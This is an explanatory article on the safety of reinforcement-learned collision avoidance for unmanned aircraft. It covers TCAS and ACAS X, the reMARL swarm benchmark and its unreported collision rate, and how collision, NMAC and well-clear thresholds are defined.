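# Safety of learned collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

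## How unmanned aircraft learn to avoid collisions

Collision avoidance keeps an aircraft from hitting another one after all other measures to keep them apart have failed. On an airliner, a computer warns the crew and the pilots carry out the manoeuvre. An unmanned aircraft, or drone, has no pilot on board to see other aircraft, so sensors and software must find them and steer away. The aviation industry calls this detect and avoid. Engineers can write the steering rule by hand. In learned collision avoidance, a program instead finds the rule by trial and error in a simulator, where it flies thousands or millions of encounters and gets a score for each.

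Any learned collision avoidance rule has a high standard to meet. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970, although traffic has grown eightfold since then. For general aviation in the United States, which is mostly private flying, the rate is about one in 4 million hours.

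### Three layers of separation

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, divides collision prevention into three layers, which EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes as barriers between a hazard and an accident. The first is planning before the flight. For example, airspace designers assign eastbound aircraft to odd altitudes and westbound aircraft to even ones, and traffic managers limit how many aircraft enter a region at once. The second is tactical separation during the flight, when air traffic controllers direct aircraft away from each other or, where there is no controller, pilots keep their distance by eye. The final layer is last-minute avoidance, which handles encounters that the first two miss, mostly in the minute before a possible collision.

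Most learned avoidance for drones belongs to the last-minute layer, although a small quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) dodging trees has no earlier layer, such as an air traffic controller or a flight plan. Some researchers now apply learning to tactical separation too. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) describes policies that keep different companies' drones apart in a simulation of the airspace over Dallas. The layer matters to any safety claim because an independent avoidance system may still catch a tactical policy's error, but no later layer can catch a failure of last-minute avoidance.

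### One drone and one intruder

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a score. If a drone is flying to a delivery point at 10 metres per second and another aircraft is coming straight at it at the same speed from 400 metres away, they will meet in 20 seconds unless one of them turns. In aviation terms, the aircraft under control is the ownship and the one it must avoid is the intruder.

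Once a second, the drone's software receives an *observation*, which gives the intruder's distance, direction, heading and speed, and the direction of the delivery point. It then issues an *action*, in this simple case to turn left, turn right or fly straight on. The simulator moves both aircraft forward by one second and returns a number called the *reward*, which might be −100 for a collision, +10 for a safe arrival and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one complete run, from the starting positions to a collision, an arrival or a time limit. Training changes the *policy*, which is the rule that turns observations into actions.

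The mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process, which Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, write as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, P the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and R the reward. An observation is whatever part of the state the drone's sensors can deliver. The last symbol, γ, is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a future reward counts today. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

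r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The discount factor, γ, can change when the drone turns. Suppose a collision scores −100 and each step lasts one second. With γ = 0.99, a collision 20 steps ahead counts as −100 × 0.99²⁰, or about −82, but with γ = 0.8 it counts as roughly −1. If a detour loses 5 points because it uses extra battery, it is the better choice from the start at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.8 it only becomes better when the collision is 13 seconds away, which may be too late if the drone can't turn sharply enough. Shorter steps also reduce the weight of a distant collision. If the software acts ten times a second, the same 20 seconds become 200 steps, and even at γ = 0.99 the collision counts as only about −13.

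How does a penalty at the moment of impact change what the drone does 15 seconds earlier? Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, shows it most plainly. The program keeps a table with a value Q for every pair of state and action, and after each step it corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.5 and every entry starts at zero, the entry for "fly straight, one second before impact" drops to −50 after the first crash and to −75 after the second. The entry for flying straight two seconds before impact stays at zero for now, because the formula uses the value of the best action available a second later, and turning left or right then still has a value of zero. The bad value passes one second further back only after the drone has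 also crashed while turning left and while turning right. The penalty keeps moving back from the impact until it reaches a point where some turn still avoids the collision.

A table of this kind grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state, so current methods replace it with a neural network that estimates the values or produces the action directly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice for drones, adjusts the network to make actions that turn out better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy.

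Learning this way takes a great many crashes, which is the most obvious reason to train in a simulator. A simulator also runs faster than real time and provides the exact position of every object in it. But *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Multirotor UAVs* (2026) notes that simulation rarely matches all the conditions a drone will meet, and that a policy may end up exploiting a simulator's simplifications instead of becoming reliable in real flight. The review adds that a penalty for unsafe behaviour does not necessarily prevent an unsafe action in flight. The −100 penalty shapes the policy during training but is not applied once the drone is deployed.

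### Several drones at once

When only one drone is learning, the simulated intruder behaves the same way throughout training. But when several drones learn together, each drone's environment keeps changing because the other drones' policies do. A turn that worked earlier in training can fail later because the other drone has learned to turn the same way. This problem is called non-stationarity, and *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (2026) describes it as a frequent cause of unstable or inefficient learning.

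One remedy is to learn a value for every combination of actions by all the drones, but this soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially. With three actions each, eight drones have 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations at every step, and twenty drones have about 3.5 billion. A common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a second network, the critic, receives the whole scene and every drone's actions, and estimates how good those actions were. The network that steers each drone, the actor, receives only what its own drone can observe, so the drone can fly without the critic after training.

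Often all the drones also share a single policy. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) states that sharing assumes all drones have the same dynamics, kind of observations and communication protocol, and differ only in position, motion, size and goal. Sharing a policy makes it easy to add drones, but a drone may have encountered only copies of itself in training. The Dallas simulations give a hint that safety depends on which policy the other aircraft uses. A learned policy interacted more safely with a hand-written rule than with another learned policy, although two learned policies together were more efficient.

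### From TCAS to ACAS X

The last layer of collision avoidance in crewed aviation is based on an idea from 1956. John Morrel of the Bendix Aviation Corporation proposed dividing the distance between two aircraft by the speed at which it shrinks, which gives the time left until their closest point of approach. An alarm set to 30 seconds then sounds at 6 nautical miles for a jet closing at 720 knots, and at 2 nautical miles for a light aircraft closing at 240 knots. A month after Morrel's paper, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The technology needed to apply his idea took decades to develop, and the US Congress required the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on some categories of aircraft only after two more collisions in California, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986.

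TCAS II, the generation now in service, is a large set of hand-written rules. As Katz and colleagues explain, the logic extends both flight paths in straight lines and compares the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance with fixed thresholds. If the crew needs to act, the logic projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second delay for the pilot's reaction, and picks the one that gives more vertical separation. It then tries the available instructions in that direction and issues the mildest one that gives enough separation. In their worked example, which requires 400 feet, stopping the climb is not enough but descending at 1,500 feet per minute is, so the logic does not issue the stronger instruction to descend at 2,500.

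Earlier modelling cited by the same authors estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both do and both crews respond. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. A controller had told the crew of a Tupolev to descend, and they did so although TCAS instructed them to climb. The crew of the approaching Boeing also descended, following their own TCAS instruction. The software could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but according to EUROCONTROL it failed to do so when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height.

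Engineers fixed that flaw in the next version, but interlocking rules are difficult to fix because changing any one of them can alter the collision risk and the rate of false alarms in ways that are hard to predict. James Kuchar of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tests the successor system, calls TCAS "extremely successful but also very rigid" in the laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025).

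That successor is ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration began supporting at the start of the 2010s. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties, high for a collision and lower for an alert, instead of writing the avoidance rules one by one. A computer then used these to work out the best action for every situation before any aircraft took off.

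The version for vertical manoeuvres describes an encounter with five quantities: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous instruction and the time until the two are no longer safely apart horizontally. In the model, the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. The calculation, known as dynamic programming, starts at the moment of collision and works backward one step at a time. At each step, it averages over the possible outcomes of each action in each situation and stores the results in a large table. In flight, the computer weights the table's entries by how probable each situation is, given the errors of its sensors, and picks the action with the best result.

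Some of the resulting behaviour is subtle, and nobody had to write it as a rule. When both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is at nearly the same height but still some way off, the best action is to wait, because it is not yet clear whether the intruder will end up above or below.

ACAS X therefore uses the same mathematics as the delivery drone. Its designers wrote the transition probabilities themselves, so the computer can work backward through every cell of the table and calculate what Q-learning has to learn by trial and error, including crashes. But the table can become very large. The version for horizontal manoeuvres has six continuous quantities, and cutting each into only 20 steps gives 20⁶, or 64 million, situations, before counting the previous instruction. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, needs no such grid, but Katz and colleagues find these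 techniques "often brittle" and in need of careful tuning to be safe. Some of them helped to design ACAS X, so they are hardly neutral, but they also have more experience than most of getting a regulator to approve an optimised policy.

As of mid-2026, at least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS II, and the move to its successors has barely begun. ACAS Xa, the replacement for large aircraft, has had European approval since March 2025, but nobody has deployed it, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The variants for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu (for smaller aircraft), can command turns as well as climbs and descents. Both have published standards, and the manufacturer ACSS plans to certify its Xu equipment in 2027.

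### Neural networks for small drones

Robotics researchers started from a different machine, a quadrotor flying through a wood. It carries a small computer and a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view, and it must avoid mostly trees, a few metres away. In the traditional design, separate modules build a map, plan a path and follow it, and their delays add up. An end-to-end policy replaces most or all of these modules with one neural network. In *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026), the network turns depth images directly into low-level control commands. It was trained in a differentiable simulator, whose equations give the exact effect of a small change in an action on the outcome, so the training program does not have to estimate this from many random trials. The researchers flew the policy through a real forest with about one obstacle per square metre.

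*Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) describes a method that also builds on Morrel's division. It uses the simulator's exact data on every moving object to map future collision risk, based on the closest point of approach. The network learns to predict this map from camera images, because they are all it has in real flight.

These policies are improving quickly on the tasks their developers set. *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) added two terms to the reward, one that encourages the drone to look where it is going and one that discourages drifting sideways. Over 2,304 simulated flights per policy, in scenarios absent from training, it had 65% fewer collisions than the best earlier method. The improvement was statistically significant among fixed obstacles. Collisions also fell among moving obstacles, which are more like an intruder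 aircraft, but that difference was not significant across the full test suite.

Research on multiple drones is less mature. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, flew a quadrotor swarm outdoors with one shared policy and only onboard sensors, but the swarm's task was to chase and encircle a target. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers two drones, only in simulation. Formal safety guarantees are even rarer. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, regard the lack of them as a typical weakness of purely learned methods, and they add a separate safety filter that corrects the network's commands in flight.

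The table in ACAS X and the network on a quadrotor are each the best solution a computer could find to a problem that people specified beforehand. They chose how close two aircraft may come before the simulator records a collision, how sharply the drone may turn, what earns reward and how the intruder moves. The optimisation takes these choices as given, so a policy can avoid every collision in its simulator and still be dangerous outside it. The remaining question is which choices in training determine whether the behaviour is safe in flight.

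## What a simulated multi-drone benchmark contains

All of these choices are easy to find in reMARL, a small simulated benchmark. *A Learning Framework For Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms* (Huang, Zhang and Huang, 2025) uses it to train a swarm, a group of drones on one mission, to fly past moving obstacles without hitting them or each other. The paper was posted in July 2025, while under review for AAAI 2026, a large AI conference. It had not been revised by January 2026, and the University of Otago's research archive still listed it as a preprint in June 2026. *Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms Using Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhang, 2025) shares one author with it but describes a different method, which uses a hand-written rule for quick reactions and learning for long-term planning.

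Two earlier systems by the same three authors provide numbers that are missing from the reMARL paper. *CoDe* (Huang, Zhang and Huang, 2024) presents a learned policy for swarms of up to three drones. A first version, called MACA, appeared in *Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Credit Assignment* (Huang, Zhang and Huang, 2022). *E2CoPre* (Huang, Zhang and Huang, 2023) presents a planner that searches for a new path at every step of the flight and learns nothing in advance.

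### A flat square with moving obstacles

In reMARL's simulator, the drones start on the left side of a flat square and the obstacles on the right. Each drone has a planned path to its own target, and the obstacles fly towards the swarm with some randomness. An episode ends when all the drones have arrived, or as soon as the distance between a drone and an obstacle or another drone falls below the collision threshold, d_col.

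At each step, a drone's policy chooses only a change of heading, of up to 45 degrees to either side. Speed and altitude stay constant. Huang and colleagues justify both restrictions on the grounds that changing altitude and hard braking or acceleration take much more energy than level flight. A real multirotor can stop, hover or climb over an obstacle, but a policy trained in this simulation can't, even when that is the only way to avoid a collision. The paper doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so the maximum turn rate is unknown.

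The drone's observation is a table with four numbers in each row. The first row holds the drone's own position and velocity. The second holds the velocity planned for the swarm before the encounter and the position of a "virtual centre", an imaginary point ahead of the group that keeps moving at its initial velocity throughout the episode. Each obstacle within range of the drone's laser scanner adds another row, so the policy receives 16 numbers when two obstacles are in view.

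None of these rows describes another drone. Huang and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the observation does not grow with the number of drones and the drones don't have to exchange data. They call the table one possible design, so a later version could include the neighbours. Without that information, a drone cannot measure where its neighbours are, and can stay clear of them only if all the drones have learned paths that do not meet.

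### The potential field

The reward relies on a *potential field*, which gives every point of the square a height, like a relief map with obstacles as hills. Huang and colleagues want the drones to follow contour lines, because a drone that follows one around a hill never reaches the summit, and two drones on contours of different heights never meet.

For a point q at distance d from an obstacle, the height is

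Φₒ(q) = max(vₒ, vₛ) / d_safe², if d ≤ d_safe

Φₒ(q) = max(vₒ, vₛ) / d², if d_safe < d ≤ Rₒ

Φₒ(q) = 0, if d > Rₒ

Here vₒ is the obstacle's speed and vₛ is the swarm's. Using the larger of the two gives even a stationary obstacle a hill. The distance a drone should keep from an obstacle is d_safe, and Rₒ is the range beyond which the obstacle has no influence. The virtual centre also has a hill, with height vₛ/d² out to a range Rₛ. The complete field Φ is the sum of all the hills.

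E2CoPre uses a speed of 10 metres per second and a d_safe of 20 metres, so an obstacle becomes a plateau 20 metres in radius and 10/20² = 0.025 high. At 40 metres, the height is a quarter of that. The slope outside the plateau is 2v/d³, where v is the speed and d is the distance from the obstacle, so it is steepest at the edge and one eighth as steep at 40 metres. On the plateau, the obstacle contributes no slope.

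A cost function then scores the drone's path:

f(S) = ∫ [½·|S″(ρ)|² − ½·|∇Φ(S(ρ))|²] dρ

S is the path, consisting of the stretch just flown and the piece that the latest action adds, and ρ is the distance along it. S″ measures how sharply the path bends, and ∇Φ is the slope of the field. The cost is low when the path bends little and stays where the field is steep. Around a single obstacle, the field is steepest on the ring at d_safe. The formula is adapted from the active contour model, which image-processing programs use to trace the outline of an object.

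E2CoPre first reduces the field to two values, one for points higher than the drone's current position and one for lower points, so the only edge to follow is the drone's own contour. The reMARL formula omits this step and uses the slope directly. A point on the steep ring therefore scores the same whether the path runs along the ring or cuts across it, although a path that cuts across soon leaves the steep ground. The reward thus encourages the drone to follow contours less strongly than the hiker comparison suggests.

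### The reward

The full reward for one step is

r = −f(S, Φ) + r_form · r_collide

The first part is the contour term, which is the path cost with its sign reversed. In the second part, r_form is the cosine of the angle between the drone's actual velocity and its planned one. It is 1 when the drone is on course, about 0.71 when it is 45 degrees off and 0 at a right angle. The last factor, r_collide, is 1 in normal flight and 0 when the drone is closer to an obstacle than the threshold. A collision therefore removes the bonus for staying on course and ends the episode, but adds no separate penalty.

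As defined, r_collide covers only the distance to obstacles. To keep the drones apart from each other, Huang and colleagues use *particle swarm optimisation*, a search method whose "particles" are candidate answers, not drones. Each candidate moves through the space of possible answers, drawn partly towards the best answer it has found and partly towards the best that any candidate has found. Here a candidate is a full set of drone positions, or 20 coordinates for ten drones. The search minimises a penalty that is infinite if two drones are closer than a set distance, and otherwise rises with the smallest gap between drones and with the largest shift that any drone has to make. (The printed formula uses the symbol for distance to obstacles instead of the one for the gap between drones, but the text makes clear that the gap is meant.) The search therefore settles on positions that just satisfy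 the spacing rule and require little movement. These positions determine which contours the reward favours.

This search is slow, but Huang and colleagues point out that its speed does not matter because only training needs it. In flight, each drone runs just its policy, a network with a single hidden layer of 256 units. The spacing rule is a hard constraint on the paths the reward favours, but nothing enforces it on the paths the drones fly. The reMARL paper describes no equivalent of MACA's emergency rule, which replaced an action in flight if the next position would be too close to something.

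### What the tests measured

The benchmark had eight set-ups, with 2, 3, 5, 7 or 10 drones and one obstacle, or 3, 5 or 7 drones and two obstacles. Huang and colleagues compared reMARL with five established methods for training several agents: IQL, VDN, QMIX, COMA and MAPPO. In IQL each drone learns on its own. VDN and QMIX divide a value for the whole team into individual shares, while COMA and MAPPO use a central critic during training. The drones in reMARL also learn individually, using DDPG, an algorithm suited to continuous actions such as a turn of any angle. reMARL earned the highest reward in the larger swarms, while the established methods did better only in the smallest.

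The paper attributes this result to the contour term, since DDPG has no mechanism for cooperation. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the five other methods were trained on the second part of the reward alone and DDPG was not tested without the contour term. The learning curves also show only reward, which a policy can increase without colliding less often.

A second comparison sets reMARL against a planner based on the same potential field, with a collision threshold of 20:

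| | Planner | reMARL |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time (seconds) | 0.48 ± 0.05 | 0.006 ± 0.03 |
| Energy cost (from curvature) | 134.88 ± 8.3 | 19.72 ± 31.8 |
| Minimum distance, drone to obstacle | 38.70 | 24.78 |
| Minimum distance, drone to drone | 40.31 | 29.45 |

The gain in speed is easy to believe, because one pass through a small network takes far less computing than a search. At 10 metres per second, a drone travels nearly 5 metres while the planner calculates and 6 centimetres while the network does. It is less clear which planner was timed. Huang and colleagues cite their 2021 method, but E2CoPre reports 0.92 seconds for that method and 0.48 ± 0.05 seconds for its own.

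"Energy" here means the curvature of the path added up along its length, because in E2CoPre's energy model, for a drone at constant speed over a step of fixed length, only the energy used for turning depends on the path. Over a whole flight, a detour also uses more energy because it is longer, and the measure leaves this out. Curvature added up along a path is the total angle turned, in radians, and 134.88 radians would be more than 21 full circles, so the figures must be on some other scale, which the paper does not give. A spread of 31.8 around an average of 19.72, for a quantity that can't be negative, suggests that most flights were nearly straight and a few had a great deal of turning.

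The smaller distances avoid detours, and the paper's table lists them as improvements of 35.96% for obstacles and 26.94% between drones. But the margin above the threshold of 20 fell by about three quarters for the nearest obstacle, from 18.70 to 4.78, and by about half between drones.

The paper gives no units for these distances. They may be in metres, since MACA used a threshold of 20 metres for obstacles. The paper also omits the drones' speed, the number of simulated test flights and which of the eight set-ups the table refers to. It mentions no sensor errors or wind, and there was no flight test.

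The most serious omission is a collision rate. E2CoPre's authors compared their planner with CoDe over 100 simulated flights each, with three drones and two obstacles. CoDe's minimum distances were larger, 19.83 metres to obstacles against 15.62 and 28.26 metres between drones against 10.98, yet 3% of its flights ended in a collision and none of the planner's did. Both can be true because Huang and colleagues took the minimum distances only from flights without a collision. If they did the same for reMARL, which they do not specify, then a minimum of 24.78 is compatible with any number of crashes. (Three collisions against none in 100 flights could also be chance, and a planner with no collisions in 100 flights might still have a true rate of up to about 3%.)

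### The claim that safety is "guaranteed"

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that reMARL's drones fly closer to obstacles and to each other, but write that "safety is still guaranteed". Their paper contains two arguments for this. One is geometric:

1. Obstacles are peaks of the field, and contours never pass through a peak.
2. Contours never cross, and the particle swarm search keeps the drones' contours a set distance apart.
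3. A policy that maximises the reward flies along contours.
4. Therefore the drones hit neither the obstacles nor each other.

The other is empirical:

1. The minimum distances in the tests were 24.78 and 29.45.
2. A collision is a distance below 20.
3. Therefore the drones are safe.

The geometric argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is a claim about the result of training, not about geometry. Huang and colleagues give an example that goes against this premise, in which two drones leave their contours and fly between two obstacles because the contours would have taken them on a long detour with sharp turns. They present this as a strength, and it may be one, but the geometry no longer protects those two drones. Instead, they point to the network's high action values at that moment, which they take to mean that the drones "know for sure" that the gap is safe. But an action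 value is an estimate of future reward, and the estimate can be wrong.

The empirical argument generalizes from the test flights to flights in general. It also uses the simulator's threshold of 20, so its conclusion can be no more meaningful than that threshold.

### Which simplifications are common

Most of reMARL's simplifications were already present in the earlier systems.

| | MACA (2022) | E2CoPre (2023) | reMARL (2025) |
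|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 2 to 4 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| Speed | constant, 5 m/s | constant, 10 m/s in most tests | constant, value not given |
| Altitude | fixed | changes if paths conflict | fixed |
| Obstacles | straight towards the swarm | from the front or the side | randomly towards the swarm |
| Threshold to obstacles | 20 m | 10 m | 20, no unit |
| Threshold between drones | 5 m | 5 m | 20, no unit |
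| Flights with a collision | 0 to 2% | 0 of 100 against CoDe | not given |
| Avoidance tested in flight | no | no | no |

Every study in the series uses constant speed and tests only in simulation. MACA has the same 45-degree limit on turns as reMARL, and it sets the penalty for a collision to zero on the grounds that ending the episode is penalty enough. Its collision rates in the table include the emergency rule. Without the rule, MACA failed in 2% of flights with three drones and one obstacle, and in 12% with four drones and two obstacles. The missing rate for reMARL is harder to overlook because this earlier learned policy from the same group collided fairly often in harder set-ups.

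E2CoPre also requires its d_safe to be at least the collision threshold plus the distance a drone flies in one step, a condition the reMARL paper lacks. With a threshold of 10 metres and one-second steps at 10 metres per second, the minimum is 20 metres, which is the value E2CoPre uses. Nobody can check this condition for reMARL, because neither its d_safe nor its step length is known.

Benchmarks for a single drone tend to be closer to real flight. Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *CMRL*, trained a policy that takes depth-camera images and commands three-dimensional acceleration and turn rate, so the drone can brake and climb. The policy loses 10 points for a collision. They trained it among obstacles of ordinary size, measured how often it reached its goal in six environments with obstacles from 1 centimetre to 5 metres across, and then flew it outdoors in a forest.

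Work on swarms has become more realistic in other respects. *Hierarchical Graph-Attention Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers different kinds of drones and poor radio links. It also uses domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training to prepare the policy for conditions its designers can't predict exactly. But this method, too, has been tested only in simulation, and the paper leaves flight tests to future work.

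## What counts as a collision

People use "collision" for several different events. The importance of reMARL's distance threshold of 20 for safety depends on what happens at that distance.

*Contact*, which aviation papers call a mid-air collision, occurs when any part of one aircraft touches any part of another. Many simulators treat each aircraft as a point, and points practically never touch, so the simulator has to infer contact from the sizes of the aircraft. For example, two drones flying side by side, each with a wingspan of 1 metre, touch when their centres are 1 metre apart.

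A *collision threshold* is the distance below which a simulator records a collision. Whoever builds the simulator chooses this threshold, which can be close to the distance at which the aircraft would touch or many times larger. Huang and colleagues don't explain why theirs is 20.

A *near mid-air collision*, or NMAC, occurs when two aircraft are simultaneously less than 500 feet (152 metres) apart horizontally and less than 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. Each aircraft has a cylinder around it, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet tall, that the other should never enter.

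*Well clear* is a larger separation, at which neither aircraft should need an emergency manoeuvre. For small drones near crewed aircraft, a US research panel proposed 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. *Safe separation defined*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that the researchers simulated millions of crossings between small drones and crewed aircraft, then asked what level of risk was acceptable. Their data included GPS logs from agricultural pilots, who fly low, where radar coverage is poor. They left airspace around airports for later work.

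For larger aircraft, the definition also includes time. In *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025), two aircraft lose well clear when they are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, their heights differ by 450 feet or less, and they will pass in roughly 35 seconds or less. Two aircraft on a collision course with a closing speed of 200 metres per second therefore lose well clear when they are about 7 kilometres apart.

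*Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) scores a loss of well clear by how deep it is and how long it lasts, which a yes-or-no count ignores. Each second, the fraction by which the two aircraft are inside the distance limits (horizontal or vertical, whichever is smaller) is multiplied by the fraction by which they are inside the time limit, and the result is added to the score. Two aircraft at the same height that would pass 2,000 feet apart in 17.5 seconds are halfway inside both limits, so that second adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A total below 2 counts as benign and one above 10 as significant.

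### Where the NMAC figures came from

In 1968 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spent a year collecting reports of near misses. Many people had kept quiet for fear of punishment, so the agency promised immunity to anyone who reported. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (Vinogradov, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) puts the year's total at about 4,500 near misses. The form in the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), which extended the scheme, has boxes for the closest horizontal and vertical distance to the other aircraft. Pilots had to estimate both, often after seeing the other aircraft only briefly. Two decades later, *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, still warned that much of the near-miss data was subjective and covered only reported incidents.

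Vinogradov and colleagues trace both NMAC figures to a statistical analysis of the 1968 reports. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, give a more detailed history that ties the figures less closely to those reports. The 1968 study group used 500 feet in any direction, with no separate figure for height. In 1979 an FAA task force added a figure of 100 feet for "critical" cases, in which only chance had prevented a collision. Other researchers in the 1970s used distances from 250 to 1,500 feet. The cylinder appeared in December 1983, in a safety study of TCAS. People who had worked on TCAS told Weinert and colleagues that one of the main considerations had been the size of the aircraft due to carry it. The rounding of altimeter readings played a minor part. Weinert and colleagues found no technical justification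 in the literature for making the cylinder five times as wide as it is tall.

The NMAC is therefore a convention that engineers based on the size of large crewed aircraft. Its main advantage is that almost everyone has used it since, so results from different decades are comparable.

### From an NMAC to contact

Contacts are so rare that even a large simulation may produce only a handful, too few for a reliable estimate. Analysts count NMACs instead and then convert:

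P(contact) = P(NMAC) × P(contact | NMAC)

The last factor is the probability of contact given an NMAC. Aviation traditionally assumed that it was at most one in ten. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, cite later estimates of 0.025 for two crewed aircraft and between 0.0006 and 0.001 for a drone and a crewed aircraft. At those rates, a thousand NMACs would lead on average to 25 contacts between crewed aircraft, but at most one between a drone and a crewed aircraft. Some research on learned avoidance distinguishes contact from an NMAC. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), which deals with air taxis, uses a threshold of 10 metres for contact and 150 metres for an NMAC, and puts the probability of contact given an NMAC at about 0.005.

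The factor depends strongly on aircraft size, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two aircraft pass each other inside the cylinder, and every horizontal and vertical miss distance is equally likely. They touch if the horizontal distance is less than their average wingspan and the vertical distance is less than their average height. For two drones 1 metre wide and 0.3 metres tall, the probability of touching is 1/152 × 0.3/30, or about one in 15,000.

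Vinogradov and colleagues point out that counting an NMAC between two such drones as a near miss exaggerates the danger and makes the airspace look full long before it is.

The conversion factor describes aircraft that do nothing to avoid each other, but an avoidance policy changes where in the cylinder the passes occur. A policy that stays far from nearly every intruder but occasionally turns straight into one would have few NMACs, and an unusually large share of them would end in contact. Underhill and colleagues multiply the NMAC risk that remains with avoidance by the factor for aircraft without it. This is accurate only if avoidance makes NMACs rarer without changing how closely the aircraft pass during them.

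### A smaller cylinder for small drones

Weinert and colleagues looked for the smallest cylinder that could define a near mid-air collision (NMAC) between two drones with wingspans of up to 25 feet. They kept the traditional assumption that no more than one NMAC in ten results in contact, and derived the cylinder's dimensions from it.

The researchers took the sizes from an industry database of 2,438 active unmanned aircraft, of which 1,725 were within the limit. The vast majority of these were at most 15 feet wide and 6 feet tall. Two of the widest need 50 feet side by side, so the researchers set the minimum horizontal distance at 50 feet. They set the vertical minimum at 15 feet, roughly the combined height of two of the taller drones. They then drew random pairs of drones and random miss distances, and counted how often the drones would touch. They repeated this for traffic with evenly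 spread, mostly small, and mostly large wingspans. Two laboratories ran the analysis with slightly different assumptions and arrived at similar dimensions.

A cylinder of 50 by 15 feet (15 by 4.6 metres) kept the probability of contact at about 10% for the first two mixes. If large drones dominated, the cylinder would have to be 50 by 20 or 75 by 15 feet. The rough calculation above gives nearly the same probability for the 50 by 15 foot cylinder. Wingspans spread evenly between 1 and 25 feet average 13 feet, heights between 0.5 and 12 feet average 6.25 feet, and 13/50 × 6.25/15 is about 0.11.

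In about 300,000 simulated encounters between drones that took no avoiding action, 76.8% included an NMAC by the standard definition, but only 9.1% did by the smaller one. Version 3 of ACAS sXu uses the 50-by-15-foot cylinder, as Bagnall, Kriz and colleagues report in *Demonstration and Validation of Remote ID Detect and Avoid*.

The one-in-ten assumption is an expert judgement, and Weinert and colleagues want others to re-examine it. Under this assumption, a small-drone NMAC is more serious than an ordinary one, because about 10% end in contact, compared with 2.5% of NMACs between two crewed aircraft.

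| | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between two 1-metre drones | 1 m | about 0.3 m |
| Small-drone NMAC | 50 ft (15 m) | 15 ft (4.6 m) |
| reMARL's collision threshold | 20, no unit | none |
| NMAC | 500 ft (152 m) | 100 ft (30 m) |
| Proposed well clear, small drone near crewed aircraft | 2,000 ft (610 m) | 250 ft (76 m) |
| Well clear, larger aircraft (with the 35-second condition) | 4,000 ft (1,219 m) | 450 ft (137 m) |

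### Clearance and margin

The planner's closest distance to an obstacle was 38.70, and reMARL's was 24.78, which is 36% smaller. reMARL's margin above the threshold of 20 was 4.78, which is 74% smaller than the planner's margin of 18.70.

How bad the loss looks depends on the threshold. For a threshold t, the margin to obstacles shrinks by

(38.70 − 24.78) / (38.70 − t)

With t = 10 the loss is just under half, and with t = 24 it is 95%. At t = 25 the same flight would have counted as a collision. Readers can't see how much the result depends on t if a paper reports only the distances or only the absence of collisions.

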